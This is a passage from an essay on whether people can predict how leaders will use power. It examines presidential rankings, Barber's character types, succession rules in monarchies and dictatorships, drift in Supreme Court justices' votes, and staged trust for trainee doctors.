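|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 7 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Filtered | 3 | 16 | 2 | 21 |

The unfiltered presidents in the top ten were Lincoln, both Roosevelts, Washington, Wilson, Eisenhower and Polk. Those in the bottom ten were Harding, Pierce, Andrew Johnson, George W. Bush, Grant, Fillmore, Tyler and Coolidge. Mukunda concludes in his thesis that the rankings support his prediction very strongly. Assigning the 19 "unfiltered" labels at random would put at least 15 of them in the top or bottom ten only about once in 1,600 tries.

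But that calculation depends on the labels being right, and several of them look odd. Polk had spent 14 years in the House of Representatives, Andrew Johnson and Tyler had each spent more than a dozen in Congress, and Pierce had spent nine. An eight-year threshold would have counted all four as filtered, so Mukunda must also have considered how they reached the presidency. Tyler and Johnson were vice-presidents who took over when a president died, while Polk and Pierce were surprise nominees of deadlocked party conventions. It makes sense to say nobody had properly vetted them for the presidency. However, Harry Truman also took over from a dead president, and Mukunda counts him as filtered because party leaders picked him in 1944 knowing that Franklin Roosevelt would probably not survive the term.

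Each of these decisions is defensible, but Mukunda made them knowing how every presidency had turned out. If only Polk, Pierce, Tyler and Johnson moved to the filtered group, chance alone would produce a pattern as strong as the one that remained about once in 40 tries. That is still some evidence for the theory, but a reader who saw only the original figures would be far too confident in it. Mukunda warned the Harvard Gazette (2012) that there have been so few presidents that unconnected events can easily look like a trend.

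The rankings are another weak point. Public Seminar (2026) calls the survey of historians by C-SPAN, an American public affairs broadcaster, one of the most widely cited of its kind. Historians score presidents on qualities such as "crisis leadership" and "administrative skills", but an opinion article from the University of Central Florida complains that C-SPAN did not define these terms. Historians tend to agree with one another, and different surveys usually produce very similar lists. But historians may share the same mistakes, and they change their minds. Between 2000 and 2021, Grant rose from 33rd to 20th in C-SPAN's survey and Wilson fell from 6th to 13th, so neither man would count as an extreme case on the newer list.

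### A prediction about spread

Even if the theory is right, voters can't use it to predict whether an unfiltered candidate will be good or bad. On Mukunda's figures, 42 per cent of unfiltered presidents ended up in the bottom ten and 37 per cent in the top ten, compared with about 10 per cent and 14 per cent of filtered ones. When Mitt Romney ran in 2012, Mukunda told Fortune (2012) that he would be "an extraordinarily high-variance choice".

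Studies of average performance have found less. Balz (2010), in *Ready to Lead on Day One*, compared presidents' political experience with seven expert surveys and found no evidence that experience improved their performance, and weak evidence that former mayors and members of Congress did worse. This is consistent with Mukunda's theory, because unfiltered presidents could be both better and worse than the rest and still have the same average. But Joseph Uscinski and Arthur Simon, whose work Sides (2011) describes, found that historians rated presidents more highly if they had served in the military or governed a large state, and that Washington outsiders fared poorly.

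Predicting the spread of outcomes can still help someone who knows how much risk they want to take. A country that is doing well has more to lose from a terrible president than to gain from a great one, so it should usually prefer a filtered candidate. A country heading for disaster might reasonably gamble on an unfiltered one. But a president's power to launch nuclear weapons is an argument for caution even in bad times, because nothing a great president achieved would make up for a nuclear war.

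Mukunda, in *Picking Presidents* (2022), tries to say which unfiltered candidates are worth the risk. He warns against narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, partly because people with these traits make a better first impression than they deserve, and an unfiltered candidate has often had time to make only a first impression. He also warns against addiction and against simple, radical ideologies. Andrew Johnson, who was drunk at his inauguration as vice-president, is his main example. The good signs are managerial skill and what the psychologist Dean Simonton calls intellectual brilliance, a mixture of intelligence, curiosity and inventiveness. Theodore Roosevelt had both. Before becoming president, he had written 12 books, run the New York City police and governed New York State.

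This is sensible advice, but Mukunda draws these signs largely from presidents whose records he already knew. A stronger test would be to apply them to candidates who haven't yet governed. He calls Donald Trump the most unfiltered president ever, because Trump had never held a government post before he first took office, and Joe Biden the most filtered, because Biden had spent 44 years as a senator or vice-president. The theory would predict an extreme presidency for Trump and a more conventional one for Biden. Many historians have ranked Trump at or near the bottom, while his supporters would rank him near the top, so both groups could say the theory was right.

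*Picking Presidents* also has to explain James Buchanan, who had more experience than almost any other president but did nothing to stop the southern states from seceding. Mukunda blames the filter. A Democratic candidate needed two-thirds of the delegates to win the nomination, which gave the South a veto, and by the 1850s southern leaders would accept only candidates who supported slavery. Buchanan became president because he would give the South what it wanted. Blaming the filter makes the theory harder to disprove, since a filtered president who succeeds shows that the filter works, and one who fails may show that it was broken. But the explanation does seem right for Buchanan, because the people who ran the filter knew what kind of president they were choosing.

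### When a leader dies in office

Predicting how a leader will govern is worth little effort if the country would have done about as well under someone else. Comparing a country before and after a change of leader doesn't show whether the leader made the difference, because voters often vote leaders out during a recession, and the economy might have recovered anyway.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth before and after 57 deaths of leaders in office since the Second World War. They used deaths from illness or accidents because the timing of these is unlikely to depend on where the economy is heading. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more after a death than at other times.

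Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed more than usual after autocrats died in office, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The effect was strongest in autocracies without political parties or a legislature to restrain the ruler. They found no clear effect after democratic leaders died. This roughly fits the second stage of Mukunda's theory, because democratic leaders face more constraints. Democracies may also filter their leaders more thoroughly, so that the successor resembles the person who died. We can't tell from these deaths which explanation matters more.

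Other economists dispute the contrast. Berry and Fowler (2021) report that William Easterly and Steven Pennings estimated each leader's contribution to growth and found that these contributions varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. Overall growth varied more in autocracies, but much of that variation may have had nothing to do with who was in charge.

A president's effect on growth is also a poor guide to how much the president matters in other areas. An American president needs Congress to change taxes, and the economy depends on millions of decisions that no president makes, but the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. A president who makes little difference to growth could therefore still make an enormous difference in a crisis lasting half an hour.

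Finally, the deaths show only that leaders differ. China's economy grew much faster after Mao Zedong died in 1976, but this doesn't mean anyone could have predicted in 1949 how he would govern.

### Barber's forecast about Nixon

James David Barber, a political scientist at Duke University, thought it was possible to predict how a head of government would govern. In *The Presidential Character* (1972), he argued that people form a lasting sense of their own worth in childhood. Those with high self-esteem can treat politics as work, while others use it to get something they lack, such as affection, a feeling of usefulness or control over people.

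Since candidates won't submit to psychoanalysis, Barber suggested asking instead whether they put a lot of energy into political life and whether they seem to enjoy it. He thought the answers would reveal their underlying motive. A 1980 essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review lists how he classed the presidents from Taft onwards.

| Type | What the president wants from politics | Barber's examples |
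|---|---|---|
| Active-positive: works hard and enjoys it | Results, being already secure | Franklin Roosevelt, Truman, Kennedy, Ford, Carter |
| Active-negative: works hard without enjoying it | Power and control | Wilson, Hoover, Lyndon Johnson, Nixon |
| Passive-positive: does less but enjoys it | Affection | Taft, Harding |
| Passive-negative: does less and doesn't enjoy it | A sense of duty done | Coolidge, Eisenhower |

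Barber worried most about the active-negatives. He believed they would cling to a failing policy because admitting a mistake would mean losing their sense of control. Wilson did this over the League of Nations, Hoover over the Depression and Johnson over Vietnam.

On 19 January 1969, the day before Richard Nixon's inauguration, Barber said on record that the main danger was that Nixon would seize on some policy or method and "pursue it in spite of its failure". He predicted that if anyone accused the administration of corruption, Nixon's first impulse would be "to hush it up, to conceal it, bring down the blinds". Five years later Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal, after tapes proved that he had tried to stop the FBI from investigating a burglary by people working for his campaign.

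Barber's forecast was remarkable, but it is less clear that his theory was the reason he got it right. Nixon had been in national politics for more than 20 years, and his opponents already called him "Tricky Dick". Someone who had studied his career but never heard of active-negatives might have expected the same thing. To test the theory, we would need to compare its forecasts with those of well-informed observers who didn't use it, over many presidents.

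Barber's other forecasts are a weak test of his theory. He considered George McGovern an active-positive, but McGovern lost to Nixon in 1972, so the forecast was never tested. He gave Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter the same healthy label, and both lost their next election. But Barber said that psychological health was necessary for good leadership and did not guarantee it, so a failed active-positive would not count against his theory. He expected Ronald Reagan to be a passive-positive, someone who wants to be liked and rarely upsets the existing order. Reagan did delegate a great deal, but he also cut taxes sharply, expanded the armed forces and fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Barber had also argued that the modern presidency would screen out passive people, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction about Reagan.

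Observers also found the categories hard to apply. John Dean, Nixon's former White House lawyer, defends Barber's approach in *Predicting Presidential Performance* (2004) and asks whether George W. Bush was another active-negative. Bush struck many people as cheerful and fond of the job, which would have made him a positive, and Barber gave no checklist for deciding between the two.

In his 1974 article, George objected to the foundations of Barber's theory. According to the Virginia Quarterly Review, he called personality theory a "quagmire" in which people use the word "character" loosely and in many different senses. Barber had written that psychologists had long been familiar with his four types, but he cited no research to support this. If psychologists can't agree on what character is, two quick questions about energy and enjoyment are unlikely to reveal it. A person might dislike politics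 because of a deep need for control, or because the country is losing a war.

Barber was more convincing about where to look for evidence. He thought a candidate's record in other high offices could mislead, because those offices are more restrictive than the presidency and leave less room for a person's worst tendencies. Glaucon makes a similar point in Plato's *Republic* about the man with a good reputation. Barber preferred to study a candidate's first independent political success, when they found a way of operating that worked for them. But it is hard to say which success that was. For Lyndon Johnson, Barber chose his time as a student assistant to a college president, well before he entered Congress.

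Carter read Barber's book twice. When a reporter asked about it, he said he would like to be active-positive. He may well have meant it, but once candidates know which type a test favours, they can learn to look energetic and cheerful in public.

### Rating presidents after the fact

Psychologists have tried to replace Barber's judgement with measurement. Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer had 121 biographers, journalists and scholars fill in a 596-item questionnaire about the presidents they knew best. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012), in *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, used the answers to estimate how strongly 42 presidents showed traits associated with psychopathy. They concentrated on fearless dominance, which covers boldness, charm and calm under pressure, and impulsive antisociality, which covers selfishness, manipulation and poor self-control.

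Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on fearless dominance, followed by Kennedy and Franklin Roosevelt, and William Howard Taft scored lowest. Presidents with higher scores did better in C-SPAN's 2009 survey of historians, especially on public persuasion, setting an agenda and handling crises. This complicates Mukunda's advice to avoid psychopathic candidates, since at least one part of psychopathy seems to be associated with success.

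But fearless dominance accounted for only about 3.6 per cent of the variation in overall ratings. That is a correlation of roughly 0.19, compared with about 0.4 for the best methods in ordinary hiring. In a survey of 47 British scholars, the link between fearless dominance and overall ranking was small enough to be due to chance.

Impulsive antisociality had no clear connection with historians' overall ratings of presidents. But presidents who scored highly on it were more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress and to tolerate unethical behaviour by their staff. This second result matters more to anyone worried about the abuse of power. It also suggests that "greatness" rankings are a poor criterion for vetters, because a president can get things done and still behave badly.

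All of these findings have a serious problem because the experts knew how each presidency had turned out. Lilienfeld and colleagues used ratings of each president's personality in the five years before he took office. But someone who has spent years writing about Nixon can't forget Watergate when deciding how deceitful he was in 1965. People may also remember a successful president as having always been bold. In that case, the personality scores partly measure the presidency they are supposed to predict.

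Lilienfeld and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that hindsight can't fully explain the results. The experts didn't know that anyone would use their answers to measure fearless dominance. The scores were linked to outcomes that don't obviously go with boldness, such as good relations with Congress. And the links mostly remained when the researchers allowed for other traits, such as intelligence and extraversion. They also repeated the analysis without the eight historians who had both described personalities and rated performance, and the results hardly changed.

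These arguments help, but not enough. Even experts who don't know how the researchers will use their answers may describe a president they admire as confident, persuasive and calm. Removing the eight who contributed to both sets of ratings doesn't make the sets independent, because other historians will have read the same biographies and absorbed the same reputation. Most experts also rated only one president, so one biographer's "very bold" might be another's "fairly bold". Two experts on the same president agreed only moderately about his fearless dominance (a correlation of 0.56) and less about his impulsive antisociality (0.34).

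The best-known formula for presidential greatness explains rankings after the fact but would be hard to use for prediction. Simonton found six things associated with high rankings: more years in office, more years of war as president, a past as a war hero, intellectual brilliance, an absence of scandal, and being assassinated. Assassination adds about as much to a president's reputation as five years in office. After allowing for these six factors, Lilienfeld and colleagues found that fearless dominance no longer predicted overall performance. Voters can know only two of the six before an election, war heroism and brilliance, and researchers have usually estimated brilliance long afterwards.

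Barber made his forecast in advance but had only one striking success, and the personality researchers collected their evidence on 42 presidents too late. A better study would have people rate every serious candidate before each election, seal the ratings, and check them decades later. With one new president every four or eight years, it would take most of a century to collect even 15 cases. Researchers could collect them faster by including prime ministers and presidents from many countries.

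### Which leaders start wars?

Hindsight may distort a biographer's account of how bold a president was, but not of whether he served in the army. In 2014, Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam used facts like military service to study about 2,500 heads of state and government who held power between 1875 and 2004. They later extended the work with Cali Ellis in *Why Leaders Fight* (2015).

The leaders most likely to start wars and lesser armed disputes were those who had served in the military but never seen combat. Former rebels were also more likely to start them. Horowitz and Stam suggest that military service makes people more comfortable with using force, while those who see combat learn the harm it does. Former rebels have already taken a great risk by fighting their own government, and they succeeded.

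This study covers enough leaders to avoid the worst problem of research on American presidents, but nobody assigned these people to armies and rebellions at random. A young man who joins a rebellion was probably already unusually willing to take risks, so the experience may reveal his disposition rather than create it. This doesn't matter much to a voter or party official, since a reliable warning sign is useful whatever causes it. A more serious problem is that countries with dangerous neighbours tend to have both more former soldiers in politics and more wars. Researchers can adjust for this, but only for the dangers they can measure.

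The result is also of limited use for judging one candidate. Most leaders never start a war, so a party that refused to nominate anyone who had served in the military without seeing combat would mostly turn away harmless people, as an agency screening for spies does. It would then have to nominate someone else, who might also start a war.

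## What happens when those in power choose who comes next?

When a king or dictator picks his own successor, the candidates have strong reasons to hide what they would do in power, and the ruler may not want the most capable one. Voters in a presidential election can at least watch the candidates attack one another's records.

An heir apparent keeps his place only while the ruler trusts him, so he has to seem loyal and patient whether he is or not. If he thinks the ruler's policies are ruining the country, he will probably say nothing until the ruler is dead. An heir may have to hide his plans every day for decades, much more often than a spy who has to hide his from an investigator every five years.

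A ruler has reasons to prefer a weak successor. *Last Step to the Throne*, a game theory paper, analyses the trade-off. An heir needs some power to take over smoothly when the ruler dies, but an heir with too much may claim the throne early. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015) argue that dictators name a successor only when they can still remove him, and that aggressive successors are less likely to reach office because the dictator removes them first. They tested this on 169 long-serving dictators in power between 1875 and 2011. If they are right, the surviving candidates are either unambitious or good at appearing so, and outsiders will struggle to tell which.

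### The crown-prince problem

In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described the difficulty a ruler faces over naming a successor, and called it the crown-prince problem. Generals, ministers and nobles keep a ruler in power in return for rewards, and as he ages they begin to wonder who will reward them after his death. If he has named nobody, each of them has reason to prepare for a fight over the throne, and perhaps to start it early. If he names someone, they know whom to support, but that person now gains from the ruler's death and is more able to bring it about, because people want to be on good terms with the next ruler.

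In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, eases both difficulties. Everyone knows who comes next, and a son is young enough to wait. Suppose a king is 50 and everyone in his family can expect to live to 70. If his heir is a brother of 47, the brother will reign for only three years if he waits. A coup that has an even chance of success, and costs him his life if it fails, would give him 11.5 years on average, so he would do better to strike. A son of 25 would reign for 25 years if he waited and 22.5 on average if he struck, so he would do better to wait. But if the coup had a 60 per cent chance of success, even the son would do better to strike.

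Rulers are right to worry about the people around them. Most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and insiders organised more than two-thirds of those exits, according to figures from the political scientist Milan Svolik cited in *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014). Jørgen Møller writes in OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) that most authoritarian rulers today avoid grooming a successor because they fear this.

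An heir can also be useful to a ruler. *The Prince—or Better No Prince?* describes a "barrier effect", in which a named successor threatens the ruler but helps protect him from everyone else. Krishnarajan, Møller and Sundell studied 27 European monarchies and found that brothers and sisters, as well as children, helped protect kings from nobles and foreign powers. So although relatives were a real danger, a king with no family might have been in even more danger.

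### Eldest sons, brothers and elected kings

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They sorted the states by whether succession followed election, agnatic seniority or primogeniture. Under election, nobles chose the next monarch, usually from a single royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the throne passed to the ruler's next brother before it went to anyone's son. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him, forced him out or killed him in a civil war.

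| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Monarchs under primogeniture reigned about nine years longer than elected ones, and more than twice as long as those under agnatic seniority. They were also crowned younger, which explains some of the difference regardless of how safe they were. A king crowned at 26 should reign about four years longer than one crowned at 30, even if nobody ever rebels.

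Primogeniture also spread during centuries when kings may have been growing safer for other reasons. After allowing for the date, parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, Kokkonen and Sundell still found that the risk of deposition was about 63 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. When they compared each state before and after it changed its succession rule, the figure was about the same. In that comparison, agnatic seniority carried the highest risk, more than twice that of election. They conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of about his own age.

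Their direct test of the crown-prince problem is less convincing. Monarchs succeeded by a brother were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne as monarchs succeeded by a son. But someone who overthrows a king seldom hands the crown to the king's son, so having a son succeed is partly a result of not being overthrown. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge this weakness.

Nobles wanted a grown man who could lead an army, and election and agnatic seniority usually gave them one, as Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* also points out. Under primogeniture, the heir was whoever was born first, who might be a child or incompetent. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed monarchs more often in states with primogeniture than in states with the other rules. Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that primogeniture took 200 to 300 years to become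 an advantage against foreign enemies.

In the long run, states that left the succession to birth order did better than those that chose their rulers. Of 19 states that always practised primogeniture, ten were still independent in 1800, and only one of the other nine, Mallorca, had fallen to conquest. All 11 states that always used another rule had lost their independence by then, nine of them to invaders. Some of these, including Serbia, Bosnia and the Byzantine Empire, faced Ottoman expansion and might have fallen under any law of succession.

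Giving up selection by merit therefore seems to have brought stability. A contest to find the best man gave every strong candidate a reason to raise an army, and a civil war could easily do more harm than a mediocre king. On this evidence, people had some reason to prefer hereditary rule, though Rousseau complained that they would rather risk "children, monstrosities, or imbeciles" as rulers than argue over the choice of good kings. They also gave up less than it might appear, since electors who had to choose from one royal family were never free to pick the best man in the country.

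The pattern may still hold. Kokkonen and Sundell looked at 44 monarchs in nine modern absolute monarchies. No monarch who came to power under primogeniture, in Bahrain, Brunei or Morocco, was deposed. At least one ruler was deposed in each of the other six countries. The sample is very small, and the countries differ in many other ways.

### When hereditary rule goes with growth

A stable monarchy may benefit the king while harming everyone else. In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) asked whether countries' economies grew faster under hereditary leaders, those whose parent or grandparent had also led the country. They collected data on 2,097 leaders in 197 countries between 1874 and 2004, of whom 6.4 per cent were hereditary.

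Economies grew faster under hereditary leaders than under others only where legislatures, courts and other bodies had little power to restrain the leader. In those places, growth was about 2 per cent a year under hereditary leaders and about 0.9 per cent under others. Where the constraints were strong, it was about 2 per cent under both.

The hereditary leaders were less likely to have a university degree, so better selection is an unlikely explanation. Besley and Reynal-Querol suggest that a ruler who wants his child to inherit has a reason to govern well, provided the elite will accept the child in return. In their model, the elite keeps this bargain even when the child is unpopular, because breaking it would remove the next ruler's reason to govern well. The elite therefore gives up some freedom to choose a good successor in order to control the present ruler. Voters in James Fearon's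 model face the same conflict when they decide whether to punish a politician or pick the best candidate for the next term.

Besley and Reynal-Querol found that dynasties were more likely to end after several years of poor growth, which fits the idea of a bargain. But they warn that their results do not show that hereditary rule causes growth. Dynasties may last longest where the economy is doing well anyway.

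Modern dictators rarely announce that a son will succeed them, but sometimes one does. Jason Brownlee's 2007 study of 258 autocrats who had ruled for at least three years since the Second World War found that elites tended to accept a ruler's son when the ruler predated the ruling party, which had therefore never chosen a leader itself. Where the party was older than the ruler, a son was unlikely to inherit. Mexico's long-ruling PRI, a party older than its rulers, managed a series of peaceful successions. As with primogeniture, whether everyone expects the others to follow a procedure may matter more than how well it picks leaders.

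### Rome's adopted emperors

The best-known argument for letting rulers choose their successors on merit comes from ancient Rome. Between AD 97 and 138, three emperors in a row adopted an adult from outside their immediate family as heir. Nerva chose Trajan, Trajan chose Hadrian, and Hadrian chose Antoninus Pius and told him to adopt the young Marcus Aurelius. All of them have good reputations. Machiavelli thought this proved that adoption produced better emperors than inheritance.

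The Romans knew a lot about these men beforehand. Trajan was commanding an army on the Rhine, Hadrian was governing Syria, and Antoninus, at 51, had already governed the province of Asia. Marcus was only 16 when Antoninus adopted him, but he spent the next 23 years as heir, learning the work beside a reigning emperor. He was also young enough to wait for the throne, as Tullock would have advised.

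The usual objection is that these emperors adopted heirs only because they had no sons to succeed them. Nerva, Trajan and Hadrian had no children, and both of Antoninus's sons had died before he became Hadrian's heir. Marcus was the first of them to have a surviving son, Commodus, and left him the empire. Commodus ruled so badly that members of his own household had him killed in 192. Marcus may also have had little choice, because a rival could have started a civil war in the name of a rejected son.

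Even in the adoptions, merit was not the only consideration. Nerva's own guards had recently held him hostage in his palace, and he badly needed a general with a loyal army when he picked Trajan. The court announced Hadrian's adoption only as Trajan was dying, and the historian Cassius Dio says Trajan's wife arranged it.

Machiavelli's pattern also depends on which emperor one starts with. Augustus adopted Tiberius, and Claudius adopted Nero, though both heirs were already connected to the family by marriage. Galba adopted a young nobleman called Piso in January 69 and, in Tacitus's account, gave a speech about choosing the best man instead of relying on birth. Otho, who had expected to be chosen, bribed the guards, and they murdered Galba and Piso five days after the adoption, before Piso could rule.

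### Lenin's warning about Stalin

The Soviet Union had neither an heir nor a settled way of choosing one. Rush argues in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* (published online in 2011) that every personal dictatorship is heading for a succession crisis, and that the prospect of one affects how people behave long before the ruler dies.

In December 1922, Lenin was seriously ill and dictated notes on his leading colleagues. Stalin had been the party's general secretary for less than nine months. Lenin wrote that Stalin had gathered enormous power in that post and might not always use it carefully. In January he added that Stalin was "too rude" and that the party should find a way to remove him from the post.

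Lenin's notes were much better evidence than most vetters have. He had supported Stalin's appointment and was now judging how Stalin behaved with real power. The party leadership heard the notes in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death, and kept Stalin in his post. Two of its members, Zinoviev and Kamenev, argued for him because they were more afraid of Trotsky, and Stalin had both of them shot in 1936.

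Lenin's warning about Stalin looks clearer now than it did then. Lenin found fault with all the main candidates, including Trotsky, whom he thought too sure of himself, so his colleagues could not simply choose the one he approved of. He complained that Stalin was rude and disloyal to comrades, but he did not predict mass murder. The historian Stephen Kotkin questions whether Lenin dictated the notes. If they are genuine, Lenin saw the right danger, and his colleagues ignored it because removing Stalin would have helped a rival.

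### Gorbachev and Xi

The Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party, chose two elderly and sick leaders in a row, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, and each died within about 15 months of taking office. In March 1985 it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who at 54 was its youngest member.

When Mikhail Gorbachev was chosen to lead the Soviet Union in March 1985, his colleagues knew him as an energetic official who had run a farming region and then national agriculture. They expected him to repair the Soviet system. He had called for openness and restructuring in a speech three months earlier, but many party speeches called for improvements. Within five years he had allowed contested elections, let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall and given up the party's legal monopoly on power. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

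Gorbachev had spent about 30 years rising through the party, so he was as thoroughly filtered, in Gautam Mukunda's sense, as any leader could be. Perhaps he had hidden how much change he wanted. He later recalled telling his wife, the night before his appointment, that they could not go on living like this. But the historian Archie Brown argues that his views also developed in office, as modest reforms failed and he concluded that the system was at fault. If so, the Politburo could have known everything about Gorbachev in 1985 and still failed to predict what he would do.

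Many people made the opposite mistake about Xi Jinping, who became leader of the Chinese Communist Party in November 2012. Two months later Nicholas Kristof of the *New York Times* predicted that Xi would revive economic reform and probably relax political controls. He also expected the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo to be released from prison, but Liu died in custody in 2017. Xi tightened censorship, had campaigning lawyers arrested, and in 2018 removed the limit on presidential terms.

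The optimists' evidence was more about Xi's family and postings than about anything he had done when he was free to choose. His father was a noted reformer who had suffered under Mao, and Xi had governed coastal provinces with thriving private businesses. But a provincial leader who welcomed private business in those years was following party policy, and an official who disliked that policy would have had good reason to follow it too.

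Other evidence pointed the other way. In 2009 an academic who had known Xi when they were young told American diplomats that he was exceptionally ambitious. The academic said Xi had survived the Cultural Revolution by becoming "redder than red", and that he cared little about money but might be corrupted by power. WikiLeaks published the diplomats' report in 2010, before Xi took office. Diplomats collect gossip about every rising politician and people remember the tips that came true, which may be part of why this one looks shrewd today.

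By many accounts, senior figures in the party accepted Xi partly because he had no strong faction and seemed unlikely to threaten them. If so, they mistook a lack of visible power for a lack of ambition, an error that the crown-prince problem encourages. Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 with no obvious successor.

### What a fair sample would need

Writers return to Stalin, Gorbachev and Xi because what they did was dramatic and often surprised people. Hardly anyone mentions that Chernenko did roughly what his Politburo colleagues expected. Studying only famous successions therefore makes predicting what a leader will do look harder than it is.

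To find out how often people misjudge successors, a researcher would have to list every successor in some group, such as all one-party states since 1945, regardless of how they turned out. As with presidents, the forecasts would have to date from before each successor took power. The researcher should also compare the forecasts with a simple guess, such as that each new leader will carry on much as the last one did. If that guess is right eight times in ten, experts with the same record have added nothing. Even then, the researcher would learn nothing about the people who were passed over, because of the selective labels problem.

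### Justices appointed for life

Justices of the United States Supreme Court come much closer to a fair sample. The president nominates each justice and the Senate votes on the nomination. Justices then serve for life, so those who appointed them lose nearly all control over them. Each justice leaves a long record of votes, and newspapers publish what they expect of each nominee before the Senate decides.

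Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, studied the justices who had served since 1937. They took the forecasts from editorials in two liberal and two conservative newspapers. Measuring what the justices then did was harder, because the cases change from year to year. Suppose a moderate justice accepts police searches made with a warrant and rejects those made without one. If most searches before the court lack a warrant one year and have one the next, she will appear to move sharply to the right even though her views haven't changed.

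Epstein and colleagues placed justices on a single scale from liberal to conservative by comparing how they voted in the same cases. To compare two justices who never served together, they used other justices who had served with both. The method treats any shift that all the justices make together as a change in the cases, so it can miss a change of mind that the whole court shares.

They found that 22 of the 26 justices who served at least ten terms drifted. Twelve moved left, seven moved right and three changed direction. Harry Blackmun is the best-known example. President Nixon appointed him in 1970 as a moderate conservative, and in his first term he voted almost exactly as the editorials suggested he would. In 1972 he dissented when the court struck down the existing death penalty laws, but in 1994 he wrote that "I no longer shall tinker with the machinery of death". Blackmun said the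 court had moved and he had not.

Even so, the editorials predicted justices' votes well. Their correlation with the share of conservative votes that justices cast over their careers was about 0.8, twice that of the best single methods in ordinary hiring. But the editors had an easier task, since they only had to say how liberal or conservative someone was, and many nominees had spent years as judges or law professors. Forecasts of whether a justice would be wise or honest might have been much less accurate.

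The forecasts also became less accurate over time. The typical error was 37 per cent larger in a justice's tenth term than in the first, and the published figures imply that the correlation fell from about 0.73 to about 0.57. Justices whom the editors had called conservative were still conservative on average, but it was harder to predict where any one of them would be. Some justices moved left and others moved right, whereas they should all have moved the same way if holding power for life simply corrupts people.

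Even someone's first years in the job may not show how they will behave later. *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences about Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Quinn and colleagues, 2019) describes a disagreement about this. One scholar found that most justices behaved unusually in their first year, another thought the problem too limited to worry about, and a third study found signs of unusual early behavior in roughly half of the justices.

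Drift mattered most when a justice held the deciding vote. Sandra Day O'Connor, whom President Reagan appointed in 1981, stayed about as conservative as expected for ten years and then moved slowly left. In 2003 she cast the fifth vote to uphold a law school's use of race in admissions. Epstein and colleagues estimate that she would probably have voted the other way if her views had not changed.

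Presidents did not always try to predict how a justice would vote. Eisenhower chose Earl Warren to keep a campaign promise, and William Brennan, a Democrat, to please Catholic voters. Both became famous liberals, but it would be unfair to count them as failed predictions, because Eisenhower had barely tried to predict their votes.

Later presidents paid more attention to ideology when choosing justices, and big surprises have become rarer. Epstein (2023), in *Partisanship "All the Way Down" on the U.S. Supreme Court*, looked at 27 justices appointed since 1953 and found that nearly a fifth had not voted as their party would suggest. Since 2010, however, every Democratic appointee has been to the left of every Republican appointee. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Epstein as saying it would now be surprising to see another John Paul Stevens, a Republican appointee who ended up among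 the court's liberals.

Better vetting may explain part of this, but the parties have also moved apart, which makes it easier to tell which side a nominee is on. A justice's views can still change a lot without putting them on the other side. So a president today can be fairly sure which side an appointee will usually take, but much less sure how that person will vote in a close case 15 years later.

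## What does granting power in steps add to judging people beforehand?

A president who appoints a Supreme Court justice makes one judgement that lasts for decades. Many institutions can avoid this by giving someone a little power, watching what happens, and then deciding whether to give more, as some developers do with AI systems. At each step, the institution only has to judge whether a person who coped with the last job could cope with a slightly bigger one, and a mistake does less harm because the institution can still stop giving more.

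### When a trainee doctor may act alone

Teaching hospitals have set out unusually detailed rules for granting power in steps. Junior doctors have to treat patients alone to learn how, but they may harm patients if they start too early. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed that supervisors ask whether they would trust a trainee with a whole task, instead of grading separate skills. He called these tasks "entrustable professional activities". A ward round, for example, takes medical knowledge, tact and judgement at once, and a trainee might have all three but fail to combine them.

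In ten Cate's guide *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, the assessment ends in a decision about how much supervision the trainee needs. Most schemes have five levels of supervision. A Taiwanese scheme for radiographers, described in *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, subdivides two of them.

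| Level | What the trainee may do | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Does the work |
| 2 | Do the task with the supervisor present | Works alongside (2a) or stands by (2b) |
| 3 | Do the task under indirect supervision | Checks everything (3a), the key points (3b), or the key points if needed (3c) |
| 4 | Do the task independently | Does not check each case |
| 5 | Teach or supervise others | Has handed over the role |

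A trainee can be at level 4 for one task and level 2 for another. Each task also has a written description. The one for health education in *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* has eight parts, including what could go wrong, what evidence supervisors need before they decide, and when the permission expires.

*“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* describes two kinds of decision that hospitals make about trust. On a busy night, a senior doctor may let a trainee do one procedure on one patient, which sets no precedent. A committee can also give a trainee standing permission to do that procedure from then on with less supervision or none. Ideally its members have worked with the trainee, and they use evidence that several people have gathered over time. Dutch hospitals were moving towards standing permissions,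 while North American ones formally assessed only case-by-case decisions.

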